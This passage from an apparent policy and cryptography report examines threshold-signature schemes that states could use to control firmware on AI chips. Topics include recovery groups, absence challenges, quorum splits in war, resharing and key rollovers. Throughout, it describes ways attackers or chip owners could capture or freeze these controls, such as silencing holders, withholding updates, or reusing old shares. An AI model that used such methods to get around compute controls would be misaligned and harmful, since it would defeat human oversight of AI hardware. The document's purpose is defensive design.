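| 3-of-5 | 2 + 2 + 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 + 1 + 3 | 6% | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 3 + 3 + 1 | 38% | 2, at least one from the other bloc |
| 5-of-7 | 2 + 2 + 3 | 24% | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 1 + 1 + 5 | 11% | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 0 + 0 + 7 | 5% | 5 |

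Dividing the shares evenly between the blocs weakens the recovery group, even though it looks fair. With a 3 + 3 + 1 split, one bloc's exit leaves four recovery holders, too few to meet the 5-of-7 threshold when the others need it. With 2 + 2 + 1 and a 3-of-5 threshold, a bloc needs only one outsider to take control, whereas in the main group it would need two neutrals. Recovery holders from outside both blocs give much better results, but a group that can find only three must choose between 5-of-7, with a 24% chance of a freeze, and 3-of-5, which is easier to capture.

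Giving recovery shares to the three neutral main holders would link the two groups, because a threat that made them stop signing firmware would probably also stop them from releasing their recovery shares. Other bodies might be easier to recruit for recovery than for signing, since they would not have to take sides on each new rule. A court, a central bank or a university in a neutral country could keep a card and prove once a year that it still had it.

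IANA's current recovery holders are listed under New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States, which has two. If the two US holders could not take part, exactly five would be left, and they would still have to travel to the United States, because both sites and all the backups are there. For chip keys, each bloc and at least one neutral state should therefore store the encrypted backup and have the equipment to use it. Extra copies add little risk, since nobody can read them without enough recovery shares. But if one bloc has the only copies, it can prevent recovery without holding any shares.

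## Detect absence and lower the threshold safely

Recovery groups and dormant backup holders are useful only if somebody can establish that the main holders have gone. The same is true of removing missing holders from the list and lowering k to suit the rest. If a bloc of four leaves a 6-of-11 scheme, the remaining seven have a 38% chance of a freeze within ten years. Changing the rule to 4-of-7 would cut that to 2.4%.

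But a rule that drops silent holders also rewards anyone who can silence them, and keeping a government quiet for a month may be much easier than stealing its key. Under a fixed 6-of-11 rule, an attacker with four shares has to obtain two more. If the chips drop silent holders and then accept a majority of the rest, the attacker can instead silence four of the other seven, for example by jamming their communications or arresting their officials. Seven holders then remain, and the attacker's four shares are a majority.

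### How a Paralysis Proof works

One way to make false removals harder comes from *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019), which deals with groups that share a cryptocurrency wallet. In the main example, three people must all sign to spend the money, and if one disappears, the other two should be able to go on without them. The procedure has four steps:

1. One holder accuses another of having disappeared.
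2. The accuser posts a challenge on a public ledger, where the accused can see it.
3. The accused has a fixed time to reply with a signature, which cancels the accusation.
4. If no reply appears in time, the survivors get a new rule that leaves out the missing holder.

In the Bitcoin version, a secure processor prepares two transactions. One sets aside a tiny sum that the accused can spend at any time. The other moves the group's money to a new wallet that excludes the accused. This second transaction must also spend the tiny sum, which it can't do until the ledger has grown by 144 blocks, or about 24 hours. If the accused spends the sum first, the move becomes impossible. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Bitcoin's test network, a falsely accused user replied and stayed in the group, and a missing user was removed after a day.

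For chip keys, such a challenge would help with false reports of loss. A state that falsely claims its key was destroyed must either reply, which reveals that it still has the key, or give up its place as a key holder. But a reply proves only that somebody has the key. An invader who captured a signing device could answer every challenge, and so could a state that did not intend to sign new firmware.

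Zhang and colleagues partly address the problem of key holders who refuse to sign. In another of their examples, a company holds one of the two keys to a customer's wallet and counts as absent if it turns down valid requests. Chip key holders could similarly count a holder as present only if it signs an extension of the current firmware. A holder could then no longer stay on the list while letting everyone's chips expire, though it could still refuse to sign new rules.

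The method also assumes that a holder who disappears never comes back, which is reasonable for a lost key but not for a government that returns from exile.

### Why the survivors must all sign

Zhang and colleagues add a condition that protects the remaining holders. If those holders can still sign under the old rule, they may switch only to a rule that requires all of them to sign.

In their example, four holders decide by majority, so three must sign. If the fourth holder disappears, the rule should stay at three signatures. Each remaining holder can then block any decision, whereas lowering the threshold to two, a majority of the three, would let two of them act without the third. If another holder disappears, the two who are left cannot meet the old rule, and they may switch to one that requires both signatures.

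In a 6-of-11 scheme, the condition keeps k at six as long as at least six holders remain. When fewer remain, all of them must sign. An attacker with fewer than six shares would have to silence every holder whose share it had not stolen, because any remaining honest holder could refuse to sign.

The next table compares this rule with the simpler majority rule. As before, each of the 11 holders has a 10% chance of losing its share to the attacker. In the last two columns, each also has a separate chance of being silenced by the attacker.

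| What happens to silent holders | Capture if the attacker silences nobody | Capture if it silences 10% | Capture if it silences 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay on the list (fixed 6-of-11) | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Chips drop them and require a majority of the rest | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Chips drop them, and once fewer than six remain, all must sign | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The majority rule is slightly worse than a fixed rule against an attacker who can rarely silence any holders, but about 20 times worse against one who can silence three in ten.

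The condition also matters after a bloc leaves. If the seven remaining holders are a bloc of four and three neutrals, a 4-of-7 rule lowers the risk of a freeze but lets the bloc sign alone. Keeping k at six prevents this. If a later loss leaves only five holders, they can still recover by completing a challenge, but they can sign nothing until it is complete, and afterwards each of them has a veto.

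### Whether a reply can get through in wartime

This depends on the reply arriving. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can control the whole network except for one channel, which always delivers messages within a known time and keeps a permanent record of them. They use a public blockchain as that channel because thousands of computers relay its messages and a sender needs to reach only a few of them.

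Even in peacetime, an attacker can sometimes cut one computer off from such a network. In an eclipse attack, the attacker makes sure that a computer connects only to machines the attacker controls, so it sees only what they send. *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (2026) presents a practical way to do this to computers on Ethereum.

In war, the attacker may also be able to destroy the equipment. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Ukraine and the rest of Europe, but Ukraine's government stayed in contact with the world by other means. A reply to a challenge is only a short signed message, which a government could send by radio or through any of its embassies. An enemy might well block all these routes for 24 hours, but would find it very hard to block them for six months while the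 government survived.

Reaching the key may be the bigger problem. A government that has fled its capital can talk to reporters every day and still be unable to open the vault that holds its signing key. The group could give each holder a separate reply key, which it could use to answer challenges but not to sign firmware, and keep copies in several embassies. A thief who stole a reply key could not use it to help capture the chips. But a state that had lost its signing key could use its reply key to hide the loss, so the group would still need to test the signing keys in normal times.

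*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues, 2025) shows a general limit on proving who caused a stoppage. Signing two rival versions leaves both signatures as evidence, but a silent holder leaves none, and the network might have lost their message. For the standard kind of voting network, the paper proves that the other participants can reliably identify culprits only if messages arrive on time more than half of the time and fewer than half of the participants are hostile. In its method, participants record whom they blame each time voting stalls, and software looks for those whom a majority blames repeatedly.

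The first of these requirements would not be met in a war that cut communications for most of a year. Chip key holders would also have much less data than a network that votes every few seconds, because a group that signs every three months can notice who is missing only four times a year.

### Optimism's two designs

Optimism has tried two ways of dealing with absent signers in its own wallets. Its *Safe Contract Extensions* describes the earlier one, which checks each signer separately. Software records when each signer last approved a transaction or sent a message to show they were still active. Anyone can remove a signer who has been inactive for too long, and the software then resets k to 75% of the remaining signers, rounded up. If too few remain, they are all removed too, and a fallback owner takes over. Etherscan, a site for inspecting Ethereum's ledger, lists one such wallet's settings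 as 98 days of inactivity and a minimum of eight signers.

Holding the percentage steady does not hold the number of signatures steady. Suppose an attacker controls six of 11 holders:

| Holders on the list | Signatures needed | Are six captured shares enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | No |
| 10 | 8 | No |
| 9 | 7 | No |
| 8 | 6 | Yes |

At 9-of-11, the attacker needs three more shares in addition to its six. If it keeps three of the five honest holders silent for 98 days, it can remove them itself, and its six shares then meet the 6-of-8 threshold. Zhang and colleagues' condition would require all eight remaining holders to sign, so either of the two honest ones could stop the attacker.

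The other signers could also wrongly remove someone who is still active. Optimism's *Liveness Guard* therefore rates it as a critical fault if an active signer has no way to show activity.

In February 2026, Optimism described a replacement for the earlier design, citing two problems. Malicious signers could approve just enough to prove they were active while blocking everything else. The design also inconvenienced signers who rarely act but are useful as backups, because they had to keep proving their presence or lose their places.

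The new design tests the whole group. Only the fallback owner can issue a challenge, and a full quorum of signers must approve a simple transaction to answer it. If they don't answer in time, the fallback owner gains sole control and appoints a working set of signers. If some signers are blocking the group's business, the honest ones can let the fallback owner take over by refusing to answer the challenge.

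Optimism says this works against malicious signers only if k is more than half of n, because otherwise they could answer the challenges by themselves. In practice, k has to be higher still to help. Under 6-of-11, blocking a signature takes six holders, who could also sign whatever they liked. Under 7-of-11, five holders can block a signature but cannot answer a challenge alone, so the fallback owner can rescue the other six.

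The other limit is that the fallback owner must be more secure than the group it rescues, and nobody can keep finding more secure owners indefinitely. Optimism suggests that two very well guarded groups could serve as each other's fallback. This requirement is a serious obstacle for chip keys, because it is hard to name a body that the great powers would trust more than a group of themselves, and that body would have 1-of-1 control of every chip once it took over.

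Optimism's *Safer Safes*, the specification for the new design, assumes that the fallback owner is honest and active, and that the ledger receives messages promptly and has reliable timestamps. If a wallet also delays every transaction so that signers can cancel a bad one, the time allowed for answering a challenge must be at least twice that delay.

*Optimism SaferSafes Security Review* (MiloTruck and R0bert, 2025) describes a way around this requirement. Signers could lengthen the delay while the feature was off, then switch it on without the software checking the new setting. A fully active group would then have been too slow to answer, and the fallback owner could have taken its wallet. Optimism fixed this fault. The review also reports that if signers switched the recovery software off during a challenge, the clock kept running, so they could lose the wallet soon after switching the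 software back on. Optimism responded by adding a step to its written instructions. On chips, either mistake might be impossible to fix, because the correction would need signatures from the group that had just lost control.

Optimism has not moved all its wallets to the new design. In March 2026, according to the monitoring site L2BEAT, two 5-of-7 wallets belonging to the Optimism Foundation used it, but the Security Council's 10-of-13 wallet still used the earlier design. The network upgrades that L2BEAT describes need approval from both the council and one of these Foundation wallets, which is also the council's fallback owner. If six council members became inactive and someone removed them, that Foundation wallet could give both approvals.

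### How both sides of a split can form a quorum

Ethereum makes absent participants count for less as time passes. Its validators are computers that vote on the ledger, and each vote's weight depends on the validator's deposit. Validators with two-thirds of the total weight must agree before an entry becomes final. If validators with more than a third of the weight are offline, nothing becomes final, and after four voting rounds (about 26 minutes) an "inactivity leak" begins. Missing validators then lose part of their deposits at a growing rate until those still online have two-thirds of the remaining weight.

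eth2book's *Inactivity leak*, in its January 2026 edition, calculates that a validator who stays offline reaches the limit for expulsion after 4,686 rounds, which is almost three weeks. The leak first started on the live network in May 2023, when final agreement stopped for nine rounds, or about an hour.

The quorum recovers mostly because the absent validators' deposits shrink. Expelling them does little to help. Sigma Prime's *Inactivity leak under MaxEB (EIP-7251)* explains that validators leave through a queue, which would take months to clear if more than a third had to leave.

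The method assumes that the missing validators are really gone. Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024), in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*, calculate what happens if a network failure instead splits honest validators into two equal halves that can each still communicate internally. Each half continues its own copy of the ledger, on which the other half appears to be missing. *Inactivity Leak unveiled* gives the example of a lost connection between Europe and America, and notes that a validator can be expelled on one copy and lose nothing on the other.

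At first, each side has only 50% of the deposits, so neither can make anything final. In the model that Pavloff and colleagues use, the deposits of missing validators shrink after t rounds to this fraction of their original size:

Remaining fraction = e^(−t²/2²⁵)

When the missing half's deposits have halved, the active half has two-thirds of the total. This takes about 4,820 rounds, or 21 days, and the expulsions start at about the same time. Both sides can then finalize contradictory entries, even though every validator has followed the rules. With an uneven split, the larger side reaches two-thirds sooner, in about two weeks if it starts with 60% of the deposits.

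Dishonest validators who can reach both sides speed this up by voting on both copies of the ledger. They cut the time to about two weeks if they hold 20% of the deposits, and to about two days if they hold 33%. Their double votes prove they cheated, but nobody sees both votes until the connection returns, and by then the two copies can't be reconciled under Ethereum's rules.

Ethereum's designers knowingly accepted this risk. According to eth2book, people sometimes describe the aim as surviving World War III, and a permanent split is a reasonable outcome if nobody can repair the network within a few weeks. *Cassandra* (2026) describes the opposite choice, in which a network keeps its quorum rule during a split. The two sides cannot make contradictory decisions, but if neither has a quorum, both stop and cannot run the recovery procedure, which also needs a quorum.

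### A war between blocs

Chip key holders would face the same choice. Suppose there are eleven holders, made up of two blocs of four and three neutrals, and a war divides them so that bloc A can communicate with two neutrals and bloc B with the third. The chips on each side receive signatures and news only from that side.

| Rule | Chips on A's side (six holders) | Chips on B's side (five holders) |
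|---|---|---|
| Fixed 6-of-11 | All six must sign | Nobody can sign |
| Drop silent holders and require a majority | Bloc A can sign alone | Bloc B can sign alone |
| Drop silent holders and require all survivors | All six must sign | All five must sign |

In a split, both methods of dropping holders end with two quorums. Requiring all survivors to sign doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a single public record of who has survived, and each side now has its own. A long silence doesn't get around the limit on schemes with two blocs either, because each side has exactly the same evidence that the other has disappeared.

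The damage would outlast the war, because each side's chips would have a different list of signers and reject the other side's firmware. To restore the common list, each side would have to sign it again for its own chips, and a government that had removed the limits on its AI development during the war might not want to.

One protection is to set a floor for k. If the floor is a majority of the original holders, which is six of 11, two separate groups can never both reach it. A scheme could start at 8-of-11 and fall to 6-of-11 after a long silence. In the example, A's side could then sign if all six of its holders agreed, but B's side could not.

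Alternatively, a smaller quorum could be allowed only to extend the current firmware. Both sides could then keep their chips running, and they could not contradict each other because they would be extending the same rules. A side without enough holders to sign new code could not fix security holes until the other side returned. This seems the best compromise for a group that fears a war between its members, because it keeps data centres open without letting either side rewrite the rules.

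### Thresholds that fall by timer

The simplest way to lower k is to base it only on the time since the chip last accepted an update. For example, a chip could require 8 of 11 signatures for the first six months, 7 for the next six, and 6 after a year. Nobody would have to accuse anyone or prove who was missing.

With the loss figures used earlier, a fixed 8-of-11 rule has a 12.5% chance of a freeze within ten years. If k can fall to six, the chance of a lasting freeze is 0.7%, the same as for 6-of-11. But the protection against capture also falls to that of 6-of-11, because refusal triggers the timer just as loss does. Six holders who wanted to take control could refuse to sign for a year and then use the lower threshold. The other five would have a year's warning but no way to stop them.

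A chip's owner can also make key holders appear absent. The chip receives updates only through its owner, so a state with five allies could withhold genuine updates from its own chips until k fell to six, and then install firmware that it and its allies had signed. If the chips lock down when their firmware expires after three months, the state loses the use of them for another nine. If they keep running the old version, the state loses almost nothing by waiting, so a group that chooses that default should not lower k by timer alone.

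A timer can also run out by mistake. In 2020, this briefly let two emergency keys on the Liquid network do what normally required 11 of 15 keys. Blockstream traced the fault to different time settings on its signing devices and servers, which caused the servers to renew some timers shortly after they expired. To allow for errors like this, the first reduction in k should come only after the holders have missed several routine updates.

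### What a chip needs to judge an absence

All of these rules require a clock that keeps time while the chip is off and that the owner cannot speed up. If an owner could make the clock run 100 times too fast, it would count six months in less than two days. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that Intel's secure processors could at best establish that a minimum time had passed, and that the server versions had no timer. A chip could instead accept signed messages that state the date, but whoever signed them could lower the threshold by giving a false date.

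The chip also needs evidence that a key holder is absent, and it must be able to check that evidence without a live connection. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having a secure processor sign a transaction that is valid only on a ledger where the challenge went unanswered. The processor never needs to determine whether a reply has arrived, and an attacker who gives it a forged ledger gets a transaction that is worthless on the real one.

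This works because the money exists only on the ledger. But the ability to run new firmware is in the chip itself, so an attack would succeed if the chip accepted a forged record that a holder had gone. The chip's owner could leave a holder's reply out of the record as easily as it can withhold an update.

A chip could require signed statements from witnesses instead. For example, seven bodies in different countries could watch the public record, and five of them would have to confirm that a challenge had gone unanswered for the full period. The chip could easily check five signatures, even offline. But witnesses who lied could remove honest holders, so the witnesses' keys would need protection as strong as the holders' keys. During a war, witnesses on each side could also honestly report that the other side had not replied, so the floor on k would still be necessary.

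Another option is to leave the chip's rule unchanged and have a separate device make the decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for three shareholders who want to tolerate the loss of one key. They use a 3-of-4 rule and keep the fourth share in secure hardware, which releases it only after a challenge goes unanswered. Someone who broke into the hardware would still need two of the three shareholders. A chip would receive three ordinary signatures and would need no clock or public record. The hardware would still have to detect the absence correctly, but a group can guard and inspect one device in a neutral country far more easily than millions of chips in their owners' buildings.

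### How long to wait

A short wait risks removing a holder who is about to return, and a long one prolongs the freeze. The table shows both effects for three waiting periods. Nobody has measured how long key holders' temporary absences last, so the table uses a guess that they average six months and are equally likely to end in any week. It also assumes that chips lock down when their three-month firmware expires, and that the group starts the wait on the day it loses its quorum.

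| Waiting period | Temporary absences that outlast it | Effect on chips that lock down |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% | The wait ends before the firmware expires two times in three |
| 6 months | 37% | Chips stand idle for four and a half months on average |
| 2 years | 2% | Chips stand idle for almost 23 months on average |

Iraq occupied Kuwait for almost seven months, from August 1990 to February 1991, while the Kuwaiti government operated from Saudi Arabia. If Kuwait had held a key share in a vault at home, a 30-day or six-month wait would have removed the share before the government returned, but a two-year wait would not have. Removing it might have been wise, because Iraq could have seized the signing device. Iraq could also have used the device to answer the challenges and keep the share on the list, so the group would need a faster way to remove a share it knew an invader had taken.

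The waiting period should depend on what is being signed. Thirty days is reasonable if the smaller quorum can only extend the current firmware, because a mistake does little harm and a delay may stop every chip. Six months is easier to defend for signing new code, because a government has time to find a way to reply and an attacker has to keep it silent throughout. Extensions allowed after 30 days keep the chips running in the meantime. Two years would protect almost every holder who eventually returns, but it is about two-thirds of a chip's working life, so many chips would be close to replacement before anyone could update them.

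## Replace lost holders while a quorum remains

While a group can still sign, it can name a successor to a missing holder in an ordinary update, without an absence test or a waiting period. If it does so promptly, the choice of k matters much less than the earlier tables suggest.

### What yearly replacement does to the risk

At a 2% yearly loss rate, a group of 11 holders would need only about two successors in a decade. If the group fills any vacancies at the end of each year, a freeze under 8-of-11 requires at least four holders to drop out in the same year, which has a 0.0047% chance. Over ten years the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000047)¹⁰, or about 0.05%.

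| Threshold k | Freeze within ten years, no replacement | Freeze within ten years, yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.00003% |
| 7 | 3.6% | 0.001% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.05% |
| 9 | 32.6% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 18% |
| 11 | 89.2% | 89.2% |

An 8-of-11 scheme with yearly replacement is about 16 times less likely to freeze than a 6-of-11 scheme without replacement, and an attacker needs two more shares to capture it. Replacement doesn't help a scheme that requires every holder to sign, because a missing holder would have to sign its own replacement. Slower replacement raises the risk of freezing, which is 3.2% for k = 8 and 16% for k = 9 if the group fills vacancies only every five years.

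These figures assume that losses are independent. If 10% of each holder's risk comes from events that remove everyone at once, the ten-year risk for 8-of-11 is about 2.0%, and faster replacement can't reduce it. If a bloc of four left, the remaining seven holders would be too few to appoint anyone under 8-of-11.

Under 6-of-11, those seven could still sign. If they leave the four seats empty, they have a 38% chance of losing the quorum within ten years. If they take a year to fill the seats, the chance of losing it during that year is 0.8%, and the risk afterwards is negligible. But they have to choose the successors carefully, because if the remaining bloc of four gets allies into two of the vacant seats, it has six votes and can sign alone.

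The calculation also assumes that the group agrees on successors. Half of the 2% rate comes from refusal or withdrawal, and a state that is withholding its signature will probably object to losing its seat. If the group replaces holders that lose their keys but never those that refuse to sign, the ten-year risk for 8-of-11 is at least 1.6%. Requiring consensus on appointments would be worse. One member of the World Trade Organization used such a rule to block every new judge.

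Appointing a new holder should require at least k signatures. A lower threshold would be unsafe because a chip can't verify that a seat is vacant. If four signatures were enough to fill a seat, four allies could replace the other holders one by one. The group can make agreement easier by listing acceptable successors before anyone leaves.

### Give the successor a share of the same key

With a threshold signature, the holders can replace a member without changing anything on the chips. The method builds on the refresh described earlier, which adds shares of zero to the existing shares. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995), every holder deals shares of zero to all the others, then erases its old share.

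In the earlier example, an attacker has a 0.03% chance of capturing a 6-of-11 scheme over ten years. If the holders renew their shares every year, the attacker has to collect six shares within one year, and the chance falls to about one in 170 million. This estimate is far too optimistic if the attacker has lasting access. Herzberg and colleagues assume that someone can remove an intruder from a machine, for example by rebooting it, but a corrupt official can sell the new share after each renewal.

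The same work includes a way for the other holders to restore a lost share to its owner without learning it. This suits a government that loses its share in a vault fire but is still willing to sign. Moti Yung, who co-wrote the work, later lost his own share in the IACR's election, which spoiled the election. The method could not have saved it, because under a 3-of-3 rule the two remaining shares are too few to restore the third.

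To bring in a new holder or change k, the group needs a related method called resharing. *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications* (Desmedt and Jajodia, 1997) covers this more general problem. In the earlier example on a 13-hour clock, three holders had the shares 12, 4 and 9 of the secret 7, and any two could recover it. Suppose the second holder disappears, and the first and third want to set up a new group of three.

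Each multiplies its share by a weight that depends only on which holders are taking part. The first holder's weight is 8, and 12 × 8 = 96, which is 5 on this clock. The third holder's weight is 6, and 9 × 6 = 54, which is 2. The two results add up to the secret, 5 + 2 = 7, but neither holder reveals its number. Each divides it among the new group with a fresh random line, and the new holders add up what they receive:

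| New holder | From the old first holder (5 + 4x) | From the old third holder (2 + 6x) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 10x, so any two of them give the secret, 7. Nobody had to compute the secret to create them. If the old holders had used parabolas, the new rule would require three shares. The public key hasn't changed, so even a chip that was switched off during the handover will accept the new group's signatures.

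A dishonest old holder could sabotage the handover. If the first holder divided a 6 instead of its 5, the new shares would be consistent with each other but produce the wrong secret, 8, and every chip would reject the new group's signatures. *Pivot* (2026), which reshares a key used for a different cryptographic task, guards against this by requiring each old member to prove that its contribution matches its old share. The new group should also sign a test file and verify the signature with the chips' public key before anyone erases an old share.

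The greatest weakness of this route is that old shares still work with each other. The missing second holder's old share, 4, gives the wrong secret when combined with the new first holder's share. But if the old first holder secretly kept its 12, the two old shares still give 7, and that key is valid on every chip. A bloc of four that left a 6-of-11 scheme could recover the key with the help of just two remaining holders who had kept their old shares.

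Nobody can prove that no copy of an old share exists, so the best protection is a signing device that never releases a share and erases the old one as it creates the new one. Backups make this harder because holders have to replace the spares in every vault at each renewal. A thief can still use an old spare that someone overlooks, even though it is no longer of use to its owner.

Renewal also works with a threshold version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard, as *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes. But if an attacker may already have k shares from the same period, renewal is too late, and the chips need a different public key.

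### Change the chip's list of signers

When each holder has a separate key, the group replaces a holder by signing an update that changes the list of signers on each chip. Once a chip installs the update, it no longer counts signatures from the former holder's key, even if the former holder keeps a copy.

Chips in storage or in transit miss the update. Suppose a chip goes into storage with the original list of 11 holders, and the group then replaces six of them, including a bloc of four. Only five of the original holders remain, but the chip requires signatures from six, so it will reject anything the current group signs in the usual way.

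The Update Framework (TUF), the open design for software updates described earlier, solves this with numbered versions of its list of trusted keys, called the root file. Each new version needs signatures from a threshold of the previous version's keys and a threshold of its own. For example, if version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 needs two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own.

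Suppose the stored chip has list 1 when its owner switches it on six years later, and the group is now using list 4. Applied to the chip, the procedure would be:

1. The chip loads list 2 and checks that enough holders on list 1, and enough on list 2, signed it.
2. It checks that the version number is exactly one higher than its own, then saves list 2 as its trusted list.
3. It does the same with list 3 and list 4, ignoring the expiry dates of the lists along the way.
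4. When it can find no list 5, it checks whether list 4 has expired. If so, it stops and reports that someone may be withholding a newer one.
5. If list 4 is still valid, the chip uses it to check the latest firmware.

The original holders don't need to be available when the chip returns, because the signatures they made years earlier are still valid. The group only has to keep every list and its signatures, preferably in many places. The chip must be able to follow the chain of signed lists while it is locked down, since its firmware will have expired long before it returns.

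The double signature also shows that the new group can assemble a quorum before any chip depends on that group. This is a weak test when only one holder changes. Under 6-of-11, six of the ten remaining holders can meet both the old and new thresholds, so the newcomer's key may never have signed anything. The group should also require the newcomer's signature.

Retired keys remain dangerous to chips that missed a change to the key list. A thief with six keys from list 1 could write a false list 2, and a chip still using list 1 would accept it. Chips that had already updated would reject it because of its version number. If holders had shares of a common key instead, the same number of old shares would threaten every chip. Retiring holders should destroy their keys or shares.

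An owner may also deliberately keep a chip on an old list. TUF limits this with expiry dates. Petrie and Aarne suggest operating licences that specify a minimum firmware version, so that a chip with older firmware stops. The licences can arrive by any channel, so this works for chips that are never online. But a chip with an old list cannot check a licence that only new holders have signed, so it has to follow the chain of lists first.

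### How long a worldwide change of key takes

The internet has just replaced the root key that its name system relies on. The change affected resolvers, the computers that look up names for everyone else. Many of them update themselves. If such a resolver sees a new key, signed with the current one, for 30 days, it adds the new key to those it trusts. These are the main dates in IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

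| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it alongside the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Self-updating resolvers should begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA is due to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA is due to remove the old key |

The whole process takes almost three years, about as long as an AI chip stays in use. Most of that time is deliberate waiting. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that trust in the new key rose sharply in February 2025, as soon as the 30 days were over. About 500 days after publication, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one. The curve was nearly identical in the only previous change, which ended in 2018.

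The last few per cent of resolvers are hard to update. About 3.5% of those reporting still list the first root key, which IANA revoked in 2019. The 2018 key change was a year late because early reports from resolvers were contradictory and the operators wanted to understand them. Wessels and Arends also report that IANA generated a key in 2023 and then abandoned it because the maker of its signing devices was ending support for them. Holders of chip keys would have to replace old signing devices too.

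The switch in October went well. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, written within days of the switch, reported no known major outages. It described an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed names, which delayed email, and a user whose ASUS router firmware contained only the old key.

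A resolver that was off from before January 2025 until after the switch has no chain of lists to follow. It depends on a software update or on its owner, who can install the new key by hand or disable the check. The owner of a governed chip must not be able to do either, so the chip needs the chain of lists.

Chips could switch to the new list faster than resolvers switched to the new root key if chip firmware expires. If each update lasts three months and chips lock down when it expires, every chip still running after three months must have installed a version that the holders signed recently, and that version can include the new list. If chips can keep running old firmware, the group should expect some to keep the old list for a long time, as some resolvers did with the old root key. If 5% of a million chips did so, 50,000 would remain under the old signers, enough for a large cluster.

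IANA plans to publish each future root key about two years before using it, partly so that it can switch sooner in an emergency. A chip's list could similarly include the public keys of a few agreed successors, whose signatures wouldn't count until a quorum activated their keys.

### Test every key

Yearly replacement works only if the group notices a loss within the year. For the root key, routine signing partly tests for losses. Officers meet about four times a year and usually produce enough signatures at each meeting for three months. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, these meetings also bring in new people. Between November 2023 and November 2025, the agendas included replacing five crypto officers and two recovery holders.

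Routine chip updates would not test every key unless the group required it. The FlexHEG check stops counting once it has k signatures. If the same eight of 11 holders always signed, the other three could lose their keys without any update failing. At the planning rate of 0.5% a year for permanent loss, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three would lose a key within ten years.

No published scheme sets a timetable for testing states' keys. A group could start with this one:

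| When | What each holder does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | Signs the routine update, or a test file if it objects to the update | No valid signature within 14 days |
| Every year | Signs a test file using each backup, with different officials from last time | A backup that cannot sign within 30 days |
| Before taking a seat | Signs the new list and a test file | Any missing or invalid signature |

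A holder that opposes an update can sign the test file instead to show that it still has its key. Signing neither counts as a failure, since the group cannot distinguish a refusal from a lost key. A holder that fails the quarterly test should get a second attempt within 30 days, using a backup if necessary. After a second failure, the group should declare the seat vacant. The whole process takes 44 days, which leaves about half of a three-month firmware lifetime. If only a backup fails, the holder keeps its seat but has to make a new backup.

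The tests must not become a way to steal signatures. If holders were asked to sign a random number, whoever chose the number could send the hash of hostile firmware, which also looks random, collect k replies and install the firmware. Holders should instead sign a readable file that begins with a fixed statement that it is a test, and compute the hash themselves. The chips should refuse to run any file that begins with that statement.

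### When replacement has to begin

The urgency depends on how many holders the group can still lose. The next table assumes that it takes six months to seat successors and gives the chance of a freeze in the meantime, again at a 2% yearly loss rate:

| Seats already vacant | 6-of-11 | 8-of-11 | 9-of-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.35% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 7.8% | Already frozen |
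| 4 | 0.2% | Already frozen | Already frozen |
| 5 | 5.9% | Already frozen | Already frozen |

Each further vacancy makes a freeze at least 20 times more likely. Under 8-of-11 or 9-of-11, replacement should begin at the first vacancy. A 6-of-11 group could apparently wait for the third, but only if no bloc is likely to leave. If the group includes a bloc of four, it should also begin replacement at the first vacancy, because if two of the other seven holders were lost, the bloc's exit would leave only five holders and freeze the scheme.

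After the first vacancy, the group has time to negotiate, so six months is a reasonable deadline for filling the seat. If a second seat becomes vacant before then, the group should fill both from its agreed list of candidates and negotiate over permanent members later. When exactly k holders remain, they should sign the appointments before doing anything else, because they could not replace anyone after losing one more holder.

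If the holders cannot agree on a successor, they can still remove the missing holder's key from the list. Going from 6-of-11 to 6-of-10 does not make a freeze more likely, since the missing holder was not signing anyway. It also prevents anyone who finds or steals the key from using it on chips that have installed the new list.
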